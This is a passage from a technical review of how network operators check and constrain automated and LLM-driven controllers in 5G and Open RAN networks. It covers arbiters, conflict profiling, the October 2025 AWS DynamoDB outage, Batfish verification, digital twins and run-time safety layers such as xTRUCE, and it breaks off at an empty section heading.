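Natanzi and Tang ran real 5G software with a simulated radio channel, one cell and one device in each slice. The agents followed fixed rules instead of using LLMs so that the researchers could attribute any instability to the interaction between agents, not to complicated decision-making. They compared four regimes, with five runs each. Each run lasted six minutes and included two 90-second periods when the load on the delay-sensitive slice rose from 15 to 22 Mbps.

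| Regime | Movement of the delay slice's quota (PRBs) | Movement of the cap (PRBs) | Delay target missed | Throughput target missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas, no agents | 0 | 0 | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Delay agent only | 19.0 | 0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents, no arbiter | 10.4 | 8.4 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents with AURA | 1.4 | 0.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

The movements are averages excluding the first 40 seconds of each run, and the percentages are shares of measurement windows. With both agents active, the arbiter nearly stopped the cap from moving and almost eliminated throughput violations in the other slice.

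The protected slice did worse, however, missing its delay target in 92.9% of windows with AURA, against 82.8% with fixed quotas and no agents. The target was hard to meet in every regime because the simulated radio alone often took longer than 18 ms. When Natanzi and Tang fixed the quotas and cap at the values where AURA had settled, the slice missed its target in 87.0% of windows. They suspect that the remaining gap of about 6 percentage points comes from frequent updates to the settings, but they have not established this.

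Those settled values suggest why the delay agent could not improve matters. The quotas of 26 and 18 PRBs added up to exactly the cap of 44, so a larger quota or a smaller cap would fail the feasibility check. The agents were stuck unless the energy agent raised the cap, which it does only when utilisation is above 92%. Natanzi and Tang suggest letting an agent propose a larger quota and a larger cap as one change, which AURA does not yet allow.

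The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the dwell time. Of the 548 proposals that AURA rejected, 537 failed the feasibility check, 11 failed the dwell-time check and none failed the deadband check. The deadband could never take effect, because the agents always moved in steps of 2 PRBs and the threshold was 1. The count understates the role of the dwell time if the arbiter stops at the first failed check, but most of the benefit may still have come from the simple rule that quotas must fit under the cap. A run with only the feasibility check would have shown whether it did.

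### Does the experiment confirm the theory?

The formula predicted a swing of at least 4 PRBs. In the five runs without an arbiter, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 PRBs during the second load cycle, so only one run reached that minimum. A movement of 2 PRBs is a single step of the energy agent. Natanzi and Tang emphasise that the cap moved again in three of the five runs, which fits the general idea that the disturbance recurs, but not the formula.

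The proposition may not apply here because g may not have been above 1. The researchers didn't measure g, and they left the most direct test of the formula, varying the step size and the loop delay, to future work. The two runs without movement are also consistent with a system that had come to rest at a limit.

It's also unclear how much of the harm came from the interaction. Natanzi and Tang note that the cap stayed still when the delay agent ran alone, but only the energy agent can change the cap. They did not test the energy agent alone, and it might have moved the cap just as much in response to the changing load. The delay agent harmed the throughput slice more often by itself (55.0% of windows) than together with the energy agent (40.2%), so it hardly worked correctly alone, even though it followed its rules.

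The study therefore gives good evidence that a simple arbiter can protect one slice from agents acting on another, but weaker evidence that two agents that are harmless alone become harmful together.

AURA's checks would work the same way on proposals from an LLM, since the arbiter evaluates only the declared change. Natanzi and Tang plan to test this. LLM agents could also add problems that rule-based agents don't have. Du and Chan warn that LLMs may make locally logical decisions that conflict across the network, and that several LLMs may respond differently to the same situation. They conclude that guarantees for the whole network have to come from the protocol that connects the controllers, and that this protocol should accept an LLM's changes only if they preserve those guarantees. xTRUCE, the arbiter that puts safety rules above performance targets, is one attempt to do this for LLM-driven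 xApps.

### Profiling applications before deployment

An operator could instead look for conflicts before installing an application. *PACIFISTA* shows why this might be worthwhile. On a network emulator, an xApp that favoured throughput delivered a median of about 4 Mbps to the broadband slice, and another that favoured energy saving gave that slice only about 5 of 50 PRBs. When both ran together, neither met its goal. Throughput was about half that of the first xApp alone, and the slice used more PRBs than under the energy-saving xApp alone.

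Unlike the AURA study, this experiment tested each application alone as well as both together, but the mechanism was simpler. Each xApp drew a random PRB share around a fixed average every 250 ms. The allocation jumped around because the xApps kept overwriting each other's choices, not because either was reacting to old measurements.

PACIFISTA runs each application alone in a test environment and records the distributions of its settings and of the resulting KPIs. It then calculates the distance between two applications' distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages the distances for the relevant KPIs into a severity index. The operator chooses a tolerance, and the system adds applications in order of priority, skipping any whose severity index with an already chosen application exceeds that tolerance.

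Two similar xApps had a severity of 0.21 and reduced throughput by about 16%. Two very different ones had a severity of 0.59 and reduced it by about 32%. A tolerance of 0.25 would allow the first pair and exclude the second. The operator still has to work out what a tolerance means for customers, since 0.25 does not correspond to a 25% loss of throughput.

Testing applications one at a time takes much less work than testing them in pairs. Twenty applications need 20 profiles under each set of operating conditions, while testing every pair would take 190 experiments. However, the profiles depend heavily on those conditions. With little traffic, an xApp that maximises throughput needs few PRBs and may behave much like one that saves energy, so a profile from a quiet night might not show a conflict that appears at rush hour.

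The severity index does not predict how the network will perform. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, address this for direct conflicts by combining the separate profiles. The most recent command determines a shared setting, so they weight each application by how often it acts. If one application acts every τ₁ seconds and another every τ₂, the first gets the weight

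w₁ = (1/τ₁) / (1/τ₁ + 1/τ₂).

An xApp that acts every 0.1 seconds would have a weight of 98% against one that acts every 5 seconds, so its choices would almost always prevail. If both acted once a second, each would have a weight of 50% and the setting could oscillate between their choices.

This method assumes that each application's decisions have little effect on the other's. In AURA's cell, that assumption would fail, because the delay agent asks for more capacity when the energy agent takes it away. Profiling either agent alone would not reveal this reaction. An LLM agent that adapts its plan to what it finds in the network poses the same difficulty.

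Li and colleagues compared a version of PACIFISTA with their own system, in which one LLM agent chooses applications and another diagnoses failures. In ten simulated cases, operators submitted 29 new intents, six of them deliberately impossible. With a tolerance of 0.25, the PACIFISTA version kept every KPI within its limits in six cases, but it did so by admitting no new intents. With a tolerance of 0.50, it admitted one intent and met all the KPIs in only one case. Li and colleagues' system met the KPIs in nine cases on average and admitted 15.4 intents.

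The comparison favours the LLM system, because it could make up to ten attempts per case and learn from each failure, while PACIFISTA had to decide once, in advance. On a live network, each failed attempt would mean poor service for some users. The test measured KPIs over two minutes per attempt, which is 6,000 of the factory's 20 ms deadlines. Still, the results suggest that an operator relying on profiles alone must choose between rejecting useful applications and accepting harmful combinations.

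### The AWS outage of October 2025

Controllers can interfere with each other even without opposing goals or any AI. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* from Amazon Web Services (AWS) explains how the company's conventional automation disabled part of its own cloud on 19 and 20 October 2025.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Computers find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produced a new plan listing the addresses to use, and three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, applied the plans. AWS ran three copies so that the system would keep working if one failed.

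The failure took five steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up process to delete plans that were much older than its own.
4. The delayed Enactor finally applied its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct when it was made, but was now out of date.
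5. The clean-up process deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and with it every address for DynamoDB in that region.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to step in. Customers could not open new connections to DynamoDB for almost three hours, and the effects on other services lasted into the following afternoon.

The three Enactors had the same goal and ran the same software, so comparing their objectives or profiles would have revealed no conflict. As in AURA's cell, the problem came from acting on old information. A dwell time longer than the usual delay might not have helped, because this delay was far longer than usual. Checking the plan's age again in the same operation that writes it would be more reliable. Belter and Głąbowski make the general point that an approval should expire when its assumptions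 change.

In the same outage, AWS's system for checking the health of its load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. Healthy equipment failed one check and passed the next, so the system oscillated between removing it from service and putting it back. The added load slowed the health-checking system, which triggered automatic transfers that took more capacity out of service. Connection errors stopped after engineers switched off the automatic transfers.

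AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the defect. It also decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail, so that a wrong automated decision would do less damage.

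## Can a change be checked before it reaches the network?

In the AWS outage, the delayed Enactor checked only that its plan was newer than the one in use. A rule that the database must always keep at least one address would have tested the plan's effect. Operators normally run both kinds of check. Bilal and colleagues describe five stages in a network change: engineers capture the intent, prepare the change, validate it against invariants and policies, roll it out in phases, and then monitor it and reverse it if needed.

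A format check shows very little about a change's effects. Formal verification can prove where traffic will go. A digital twin, a model of a particular network kept up to date with measurements, can estimate how well the network will serve that traffic. The estimate covers more than the proof but is less certain.

### Format and policy checks

The validator in the factory example checks only a policy's format. Masood and Nofal (2026), in *Can You Check That?*, measured how much slightly smarter checks of this kind can catch. They define an *intrinsic check* as a condition Q that every correct output meets. If P(x, y) means that y is a correct output for request x, then

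P(x, y) ⟹ Q(x, y, s),

where s is optional information about the network. An output that fails the check is certainly wrong, but an output that passes may be wrong too. The researchers therefore measured the *false-accept rate*, the share of accepted outputs that were wrong.

One task was to translate requests such as "traffic from Barcelona can reach this subnet" into a formal specification. A 49-line program checked that every place and address in the output also appeared in the request, and that the number of rules roughly matched the number of requirements. Of the outputs that passed, 5.6% were wrong. For example, if a request assigns one subnet to Barcelona and another to Geneva, an output that swaps them would pass both checks.

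A policy check compares a proposal with the operator's rules and other commitments. A program that adds up the shares would reject the 60% policy for the factory described earlier, because the ambulance service has 50% and the total would be 110%. Conference slides about the verification tool Batfish, archived by NANOG, give examples of rules for routers: no two interfaces may have the same address, and no configuration may refer to a policy that doesn't exist.

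Rules can also compare requirements with each other. In another task, Masood and Nofal used a 43-line program to find requirements that both allow and forbid the same traffic. It never accepted an answer that overlooked such a contradiction. However, finding no contradiction doesn't prove the requirements are consistent, and the whole system still got 1.4% of 500 cases wrong.

These checks inspect the text of a change, which may not predict its effect well. In the Cornetto benchmark for configuration repair, Protogeros and colleagues planted faults that altered an average of 0.44% of the configuration lines. The faults changed an average of 6.8% of the forwarding requirements, and 49.8% in the worst case.

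### How Batfish proves where traffic will go

Batfish calculates the effect of a set of router configurations without touching the routers. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) explains how it works. Batfish first translates each manufacturer's configuration language into a common format. It then simulates the routers announcing routes to each other until their routing tables stop changing. It uses these tables to build a graph of the paths through the network and labels each link with the set of packets that can cross it.

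To test a requirement, Batfish starts with all the packets of interest at their source and follows them through the graph. At each link, it keeps only the packets that the link allows. Listing every packet would take too long, so it represents each set as a binary decision diagram, a compact encoding of a yes-or-no rule about the bits in a packet's header. When the sets stop growing, the result is either a proof or a refutation:

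- *Reachability* holds if no packet from the source ends up dropped or in the wrong place.
- *Isolation* holds if no packet from the source arrives at the forbidden destination.

If a requirement fails, Batfish returns a counterexample, which is a specific packet that violates it.

The method is fast enough to run before every change. On a data-centre network with 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes, a laptop could read the configurations, calculate the routes and answer 100 reachability queries in about five minutes. Brown and colleagues also describe an engineer who thought a new connection to an internet provider required changes to two routers. After several rounds of checks with Batfish, the engineer found that ten needed changing.

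### A filter that cuts off the robots

An example shows how a plausible change can fail this test. Suppose the factory's control server, at 10.9.0.10, is connected to the operator's core router. The robots use the 256 addresses from 10.8.1.0 to 10.8.1.255, written as 10.8.1.0/24 because they share their first 24 bits. A router at the factory announces this range to the core router, which has no other route to the robots.

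An engineer asks an LLM for a filter that makes the core router accept only routes inside 10.8.0.0/16, a larger range reserved for the factory. The LLM writes a filter with one entry:

permit 10.8.0.0/16

The syntax is valid, and the range comes straight from the request. But on a Cisco router, this entry matches only an announcement of exactly 10.8.0.0/16, not of smaller ranges inside it, and the filter rejects whatever it doesn't match. Batfish would find the problem as follows:

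1. It translates the entry into a rule that accepts a route only if the range starts at 10.8.0.0 and has a length of 16 bits.
2. It simulates the announcement of 10.8.1.0/24. The length is 24, so the core router rejects the route.
3. It follows packets from the server to the robots. They reach the core router, which has no route for them and drops them.
4. It compares this with the requirement that every packet from the server to 10.8.1.0/24 must arrive. The requirement fails, and Batfish returns a counterexample, such as a packet from 10.9.0.10 to 10.8.1.5 that the core router drops.

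The entry should have been "permit 10.8.0.0/16 le 24", which also accepts smaller ranges with prefixes of up to 24 bits. With this correction, the set of dropped packets is empty, so the requirement holds for all 256 robot addresses and every kind of packet it covers. A conventional ping test would have checked one address at a time.

The faulty filter would have passed any isolation test, because it blocked all traffic to the robots, including any from intruders. An operator therefore needs to specify which traffic must get through as well as which must be blocked.

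### Giving the counterexample back to the LLM

A counterexample can serve as feedback for the LLM. In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to verifiers that pointed out specific errors, and an engineer stepped in when the automatic feedback wasn't enough. On its own, GPT-4 made serious errors in syntax, network layout and the meaning of the configuration. With the verifiers, it needed ten automatic prompts for every human one to translate a Cisco configuration for a Juniper router. The ratio was six to one for a policy across several routers that stops outside networks from sending traffic to each other through the operator's network. Both tasks ended with verified configurations. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the ratios measure how much work the engineer saved, not how often the method succeeds.

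Later systems automate more of the test-and-retry loop. In *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025), the verifier builds a copy of the target network, applies the proposed configuration to it and returns a report. The agent turns each failure into an instruction for its next attempt. For example, if two routers fail to connect, the next prompt specifies the missing neighbour settings. The verifier rebuilds the copy after a failed attempt, so an earlier mistake can't affect the next test.

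In the factory example, the counterexample shows where the packet stopped, but the LLM still has to find out why. More specific queries can help. *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025) uses Batfish to test a newly written filter rule directly, without simulating the whole network. If the LLM hasn't produced a correct rule after a set number of attempts, the system hands the task back to the user.

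Retrying can't remove errors that the checker doesn't detect. Suppose each attempt is correct 60% of the time, wrong in a way that the checker catches 36% of the time, and wrong but able to pass 4% of the time. If the attempts are independent and the system retries until one passes, the share of accepted configurations that are wrong is

4 / (60 + 4) = 6.25%.

More attempts leave this figure unchanged. Only a better checker or a better LLM would reduce it.

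### What the proof leaves out

Batfish proves properties of a model of the routers, and real routers may behave differently. Brown and colleagues found that most discrepancies came from undocumented behaviour, not from bugs or differences between software versions. For instance, manufacturers don't document what a router does with incoming routes if the filter assigned to them doesn't exist. Batfish's developers compare it with real router software in small test networks and check its two forwarding engines against each other. They say this has greatly reduced discrepancies but doesn't guarantee that the model matches reality.

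The proof also applies only to the conditions the engineer entered, including which links work and which routes outside networks announce. Beckett, Gupta and colleagues address this with Minesweeper, a tool they describe in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification*. It translates the configurations into a logical formula for all the stable states the network could reach, and can check whether a property still holds after failures.

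Some networks can settle in more than one stable state, depending on which routing announcement arrives first. Batfish produces the same result every time so that engineers can compare runs, but the live network might settle in a different one. A proof about the final state also doesn't cover the period when only some routers have the new configuration.

Reachability doesn't depend on how busy the network is. The server's packets reach the robots whether they take 2 ms or 200 ms, so the proof doesn't show that the factory's 20 ms target will hold under load. It doesn't cover energy use either. Batfish models routers, firewalls and similar equipment, not transmit power or PRB shares, so it can't assess most of the changes an xApp makes.

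Finally, the requirement itself may be wrong. Brown and colleagues point out that "set A of hosts should reach set B" has at least four meanings. If A is a set of control servers and B a set of robots, it could mean that every server must reach every robot, or only that at least one server must reach one robot. Some LLM systems add a further risk by generating the requirement too. The Batfish loop in *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* compares a generated rule with a generated specification, so a misunderstanding that affects both would go undetected. *Aether* (2026) goes further by having agents decide from the stated intent which properties to test and which tools to use. This could help engineers who don't know what to check, but an agent might leave out an important test.

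### Checking a trained controller

Configurations are explicit rules that a tool can read, whereas a neural network's rules are implicit in its weights. Formal methods can sometimes prove that a neural network's output meets a condition for every input in a given range. But these methods scale poorly, and they are harder to apply to a controller because each action changes the input to the next decision.

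*On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much lighter check and applies it to two controllers trained by reinforcement learning, not to LLMs. Every 250 ms, each controller divides PRBs among slices for mobile broadband, low-rate sensors and time-critical traffic, and chooses how to schedule the users in each slice. One controller was trained for high throughput and the other for short queues.

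The verifier is a set of decision trees, which classify data through a series of simple tests. It uses a user's bitrate, packet count and queue length to predict the user's slice, which the operator already knows. A well-trained controller should give each slice a recognisable pattern of service, so a wrong prediction may mean that conditions have drifted or that the controller is treating a slice unusually.

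The verifier identified the correct slice for 82% of 10,000 samples from the throughput controller and 91% from the queue controller. Soundrarajan and colleagues had too few samples for the throughput controller, so they generated more with another model. The results are weak evidence for their conclusion that the controllers behave robustly, because the test mainly shows that the slices have distinguishable traffic. A controller could give the factory consistently poor service and the verifier could still identify the slice correctly. If the operator treated every wrong prediction as an alarm, 18% of the throughput controller's samples would raise one. The researchers acknowledge that the method checks consistency and gives no formal guarantee.

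### Predicting an effect and allowing an action

A digital twin can predict the results of an action that formal verification can't model, such as putting a cell to sleep. To decide whether to allow the action, the operator also needs to know how accurate the prediction is. Suppose an operator wants to keep a cell's load below 50%, and the twin predicts 46% after a neighbouring cell goes to sleep. If the true load is usually within 5% of the prediction, it should be between 43.7% and 48.3%, and the operator can allow the action. If it is only within 10%, it could reach 50.6%, and a cautious operator would refuse.

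The decision therefore needs a limit, an estimate of the twin's error and a choice about how often the operator can accept being wrong. A person or system must also have the authority to make it. Errors found with Batfish also require a decision about what to do. Brown and colleagues report that engineers often leave known configuration errors that pose no serious risk in place, because fixing them could cause new problems.

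### How OpenTwin admits an action

Zhang, Hossen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTwin*, built a twin that includes this decision. It screens xApp actions before they reach the base station.

The twin starts from a general network simulator. A machine-learned model, trained on 300 simulated runs, estimates which simulator settings would reproduce the live network's KPIs. OpenTwin then simulates variations of these settings and keeps the closest match, a step the researchers call certification. In one test, certification reduced the average mismatch with the measured KPIs from 18.9% to 10.3%, but only about four of the 11 numerical settings moved closer to their true values. Different settings can produce the same KPIs, so the twin can match current measurements and still mispredict what happens when a cell goes to sleep.

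OpenTwin also continuously corrects the simulator's output using new measurements. This reduced the median KPI error from 14.4–34.9% to 2.7–6.5%, depending on network size. If the mismatch stays high, a drift detector triggers a rebuild of the twin.

Simulating eight seconds of a four-cell network takes about two minutes, which is far too long for an xApp that acts within a second, so OpenTwin predicts each action's effect with a simpler model. To predict the effect of putting a cell to sleep, the model moves that cell's traffic to the least busy neighbour, adds a margin for the weaker connection and lowers the predicted signal quality. Checking one action takes about 7.5 microseconds.

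The admission test puts a range around the prediction and allows the action only if the whole range lies inside the safe region, which the operator defines. After each step, OpenTwin adjusts the radius q of the range:

new q = max(0, q + γ(miss − α)).

Here miss is 1 if the result fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, α is the operator's error budget, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With a budget of 10%, a miss widens the range nine times as much as a hit narrows it, so q settles where about one result in ten is a miss.

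This rule also limits unsafe approvals. OpenTwin approves an action only if every value in the range is safe, so an unsafe result from an approved action must fall outside the range and count as a miss. Unsafe approvals therefore can't be more frequent than misses, whose long-run rate is at most α. The proof assumes that prediction errors have an upper limit, that the safe region stays fixed and that OpenTwin measures the actual result. The twin doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor one leads to wide ranges, so OpenTwin refuses more actions.

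The guarantee limits unsafe approvals as a share of all decision steps, including steps on which nothing happens. If OpenTwin approved an action on one step in five, a 10% limit would permit half of the approved actions to be unsafe. The guarantee also becomes useful only after many steps, because after T steps it allows the miss rate to exceed α by up to (B + γ)/(γT), where B is the upper limit on the error. The simulations with changing conditions lasted only 27 to 35 steps, so the permitted excess was above 100% and the guarantee did not limit their miss rate. In those runs, the radius could grow by at most 1.75 points when it needed to grow by 3.5 to 9.6. The ranges contained the true result about 85% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

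### What OpenTwin achieved

OpenTwin made few unsafe approvals in simulations. A state counted as safe if the cell load was at most 50% and the signal quality met a minimum. Without the admission test, an energy-saving xApp broke these limits at a rate of 34.6% under stable conditions and 11.1% under changing ones. With the test and a budget of 5%, the rate of unsafe approvals was 0.16% in the worst scenario.

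The test reduced energy savings. In one comparison under changing conditions, the xApp saved 11.1% without the test and 6.12% with it, at the loosest budget of 30%. In a larger experiment with the same budget, OpenTwin approved 47% of the safe actions and achieved 40% of the saving possible with perfect foresight. Of the actions it approved, 92.3% were safe. These savings are estimates from a standard formula for base-station power, not meter readings.

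Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenTwin on radio hardware with one 5G device. They weakened the signal in steps and required a throughput of at least 30 Mbps. OpenTwin approved reductions of up to 30 decibels (dB) and refused those of 35 and 40 dB. When the researchers applied the refused reductions anyway, throughput fell below 30 Mbps at 40 dB but stayed just above it at 35 dB, so the 35 dB refusal was overcautious.

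Because a base station's acknowledgement is unreliable, OpenTwin confirms an approved action from the scheduler's behaviour.

None of these experiments used an LLM. The admission test doesn't depend on where an action comes from, so it could screen an LLM's proposals, but only if the twin can predict their effects. The twin already has a formula for predicting the effects of a sleeping cell. If an LLM proposed a new kind of change, the twin would need a new prediction model, which would have to be tested to find out how wide its predicted ranges must be.

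### Switching away from a drifting twin

Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, use a twin to choose between proposals instead of approving them one at a time. Two xApps want to set the transmit power of the same cell. One asks for 10 milliwatts to save energy, and the other asks for about 40 watts to increase throughput. An arbiter considers 21 power levels from one to the other and has the twin predict the score of each:

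score = throughput in Mbps − w × transmit power in watts,

where w is the weight that the operator gives to energy. Normally the arbiter applies the level with the highest predicted score. It also remembers the level that has achieved the highest score on the live network, the "last-known-good" action.

After each step, the arbiter compares the predicted score with the measured one and updates a running average of the error:

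new average = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 × latest error.

If the average reaches 1, the arbiter stops following the twin and uses the last-known-good action. It returns to the twin if the average falls back below 1. If the average starts at zero, a constant error of 2 triggers the switch after two steps, a constant error of 1.2 triggers it after six, and a constant error of 0.9 never triggers it.

The researchers tested the arbiter in a simulation of seven cells with 42 devices. They made the twin drift by giving it a wrong value for the neighbouring cells' transmit power, then measured how far each method scored below the best possible score. With w = 0.1 and a drift of 10 dB (a tenfold error in power), an arbiter that always trusted the twin fell short by 11.19 points, while one that monitored the error fell short by 0.55. Total throughput was about 64 Mbps with monitoring and 53 Mbps without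 it.

Averaged over all drift levels and energy weights, the shortfall with monitoring was 1.7% of the range between the best and worst scores, and without monitoring it was 15.9%. Always using the lowest power, without a twin, gave a shortfall of 4.6%, so in this simulation an unmonitored, drifting twin did worse than a simple fixed rule.

However, the test favoured the fallback. During the first ten steps, the twin matched the live network exactly, so the arbiter found the best power level before any drift began. After that, only the twin changed, so an arbiter that kept its initial choice would have had no shortfall, but the comparison didn't include one. The researchers assume that the best action changes slowly. If traffic shifted quickly, the last-known-good action could be out of date, and a single lucky measurement could keep a poor action in that role. They also chose the threshold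 of 1 because it gave the best average result on the same runs they report.

The arbiter measures the twin's error only for the action it applies. While the fallback is in use, the twin could predict the fallback's score well but still be wrong about the action it rates highest. The average error would fall, the arbiter would switch back to the twin, and the error would rise again. This cycle could repeat indefinitely, although the researchers don't report such a case.

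Unlike OpenTwin, this arbiter has no safe region. It picks the action with the best score, even if every option is bad for some customers. On average, it met 74% of two targets, a minimum throughput and a maximum transmit power, whereas a policy of always using the lowest power met both. The last-known-good action is only one that scored well before, and the score doesn't include the factory's delay.

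## Can a run-time safety layer make any proposal safe to execute?

An action that worked well earlier may no longer be safe by the time it is needed. A run-time safety layer checks each proposal against the network's current state and replaces any that would break a limit. It can make every executed action safe, whatever an LLM proposes, but only with respect to limits it can calculate, and only while some action satisfies them all.

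### A simple controller in reserve

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A decision module checks the capable controller's actions and switches to the simple controller when an action would be unsafe.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a system of this kind saved an F-16. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up. The pilot was the unproved controller, and the simple controller could perform only this manoeuvre.

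The decision module has to switch early enough for the simple controller to succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every limit now, from recoverable ones, from which the simple controller can keep satisfying them. A car about to hit a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one. Similarly, suppose every radio unit near the factory is asleep while the robots are idle. No command is late yet, but if the units take a second to wake, the first commands after the robots restart will miss their 20 ms deadline.

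Engineers rarely know exactly which states are recoverable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that conditions calculated in advance take little computation to check but can be too conservative, so the safety layer may override the capable controller when there is no danger.

The simple controller doesn't always need its own proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks at run time. Hobbs and colleagues explain that such a system can keep the latest backup plan that passed the check and follow it if the next one fails. The checking software still has to work. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the capable controller, so a crash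 in the decision module or the simple controller removes the guarantee.

Simplex is harder to apply to a network than to an aircraft. Belter and Głąbowski point out that a network has many controllers in different domains, working at different speeds, so judging each one's actions separately isn't enough. An aircraft can also fall back on a wings-level climb almost regardless of what the pilot wanted, but which setting is conservative for one cell may depend on what neighbouring cells are doing.

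### Adjusting a proposal or limiting what the LLM can propose

Switching to a simple controller discards the whole proposal, including any useful parts. *Projection* replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one that appears safe. Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025), in *SafeSlice*, use it with a controller trained by reinforcement learning that divides PRBs among slices for video, voice and virtual-reality gaming every 100 ms. A separate model predicts the average delay in each slice. If a proposed division a would exceed a slice's limit ω, the layer picks the division a′ that will

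minimise ½‖a′ − a‖² subject to predicted delay ≤ ω for every slice.

Suppose the controller proposes a 50/20/30% split, which would give the gaming slice too little. If 45/20/35% and 40/20/40% both pass the prediction test, the layer chooses the first because it changes the proposal less.

In simulations, SafeSlice reduced violations of the delay limit by up to 93.24% compared with the baselines. It couldn't rule them out, because the prediction model had a root-mean-square error of 4.42 on a delay scale from 0 to 50, while the gaming slice's limit was 10 ms in some tests and 5 ms in others. A predicted delay of 4.9 ms is therefore weak evidence that the true delay will be below 5 ms. The published algorithm also has no step for when no division passes. Projection requires a meaningful distance between actions, which exists for PRB shares but not for most router configurations.

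Another approach restricts what the LLM can express. In A1gent, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Open RAN*, the LLM fills in numerical fields of policies with fixed formats. For example, the system turns a weight w into the step by which it adjusts the threshold for moving users to another cell:

step = 0.5 + w × (1.5 − 0.5) dB.

Any weight between 0 and 1 gives a step between 0.5 and 1.5 dB. Other software keeps the total adjustment between −6 and 6 dB, enforces waiting times between changes and uses a simple rule if the LLM answers too late. In a simulated traffic surge with nine cells and 20 users, 4.9% of measurements showed almost no throughput (below 0.1 Mbps) with A1gent, compared with 6.4% under ordinary handover rules.

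Limits on individual values don't limit their combined effect. A1gent's energy application proposes putting a cell to sleep if the cell passes an idleness test *or* if the LLM recommends it, and energy proposals take precedence over service-quality proposals. An LLM recommendation could therefore put a busy cell to sleep unless the waiting times, the action budgets or the minimum number of active cells prevented it.

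Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein restrict the LLM further by letting it tune only the gain of a conventional controller. On channel recordings from 78 vehicle routes, with a throughput target of 20 Mbps, the typical error was 4.5 Mbps when GPT-4o tuned the controller and 12.8 Mbps when GPT-4o set the PRB share directly. A controller tuned by hand also achieved 4.5 Mbps, so the LLM saved the tuning work but didn't reduce the error. The prompt allowed any gain above zero, and one very small model tuned the controller so badly that the error reached 21.7 Mbps, compared with 12.0 Mbps for an untuned controller.

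### How xTRUCE handles a proposal

xTRUCE, which Xia and Hu published in August 2026, doesn't try to repair the LLM's output. The agents state targets, and a conventional optimiser calculates every action itself. It sits in the near-real-time RIC between the xApps and the base stations.

A proposal is a list of KPIs, each with a target that the agent sets and marks as hard or soft. A gateway discards proposals that are malformed, out of date or outside the agent's permitted scope. The operator assigns each hard target a priority, which no agent can change. xTRUCE assumes nothing else about the proposals, which may be impossible, contradictory or hallucinated.

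The optimiser may choose only from the safe set:

safe set = actions within the physical limits ∩ actions that follow the operator's rules.

In Xia and Hu's example network, the physical limits cap each cell's transmit power and prevent the cell from allocating more than 100% of a PRB. The operator's rules guarantee protected users a minimum data rate. They also limit how much power, PRB shares, cell states and the assignment of users to cells may change at once. The safe set depends on the network's current state and the previous action, but not on the proposals.

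The optimiser then works in two stages. For each priority class ℓ, it calculates

V_ℓ = Σ β × (shortfall)²,

where the sum runs over the hard targets in that class and β is a weight set by the operator. It makes V₁ as small as possible, then minimises V₂ without letting V₁ rise, and continues down the list. Several actions may tie, so the second stage chooses among them by reducing the shortfalls in soft targets and avoiding large changes from the previous action.

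### An energy target that conflicts with a rate floor

Suppose a cell uses 50 W of fixed power and up to 10 W for transmission, and each watt of transmission gives the factory 1 Mbps. (In the real model, each extra watt adds less than the one before.) The operator guarantees the factory 4 Mbps. An energy agent proposes a hard cap of 53 W on total power, which leaves 3 W for transmission and would give the factory only 3 Mbps. Another agent proposes a hard target of 6 Mbps for the factory.

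The safe set contains every transmit power from 4 to 10 W, because anything lower breaks the floor. The result then depends on the operator's priorities:

| Priority | Transmit power | Factory's rate | Energy target missed by | Rate target missed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate first | 6 W | 6 Mbps | 3 W | 0 |
| Energy first | 4 W | 4 Mbps | 1 W | 2 Mbps |
| Equal, with equal weights | 4.5 W | 4.5 Mbps | 1.5 W | 1.5 Mbps |

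The floor holds in every row, even when energy comes first. If the energy agent hallucinated a request for a total of 0 W, the optimiser would still transmit at 4 W or more.

Bad proposals can still affect the outcome above the floor. With equal priorities, the 0 W request would lower the factory's rate from 4.5 to 4 Mbps. If the rate had priority, a hallucinated request for 100 Mbps would raise the power to its maximum of 10 W. The last row also brings back the problem of weights, because it adds squared watts to squared megabits per second.

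### The certificate and the substitute actions

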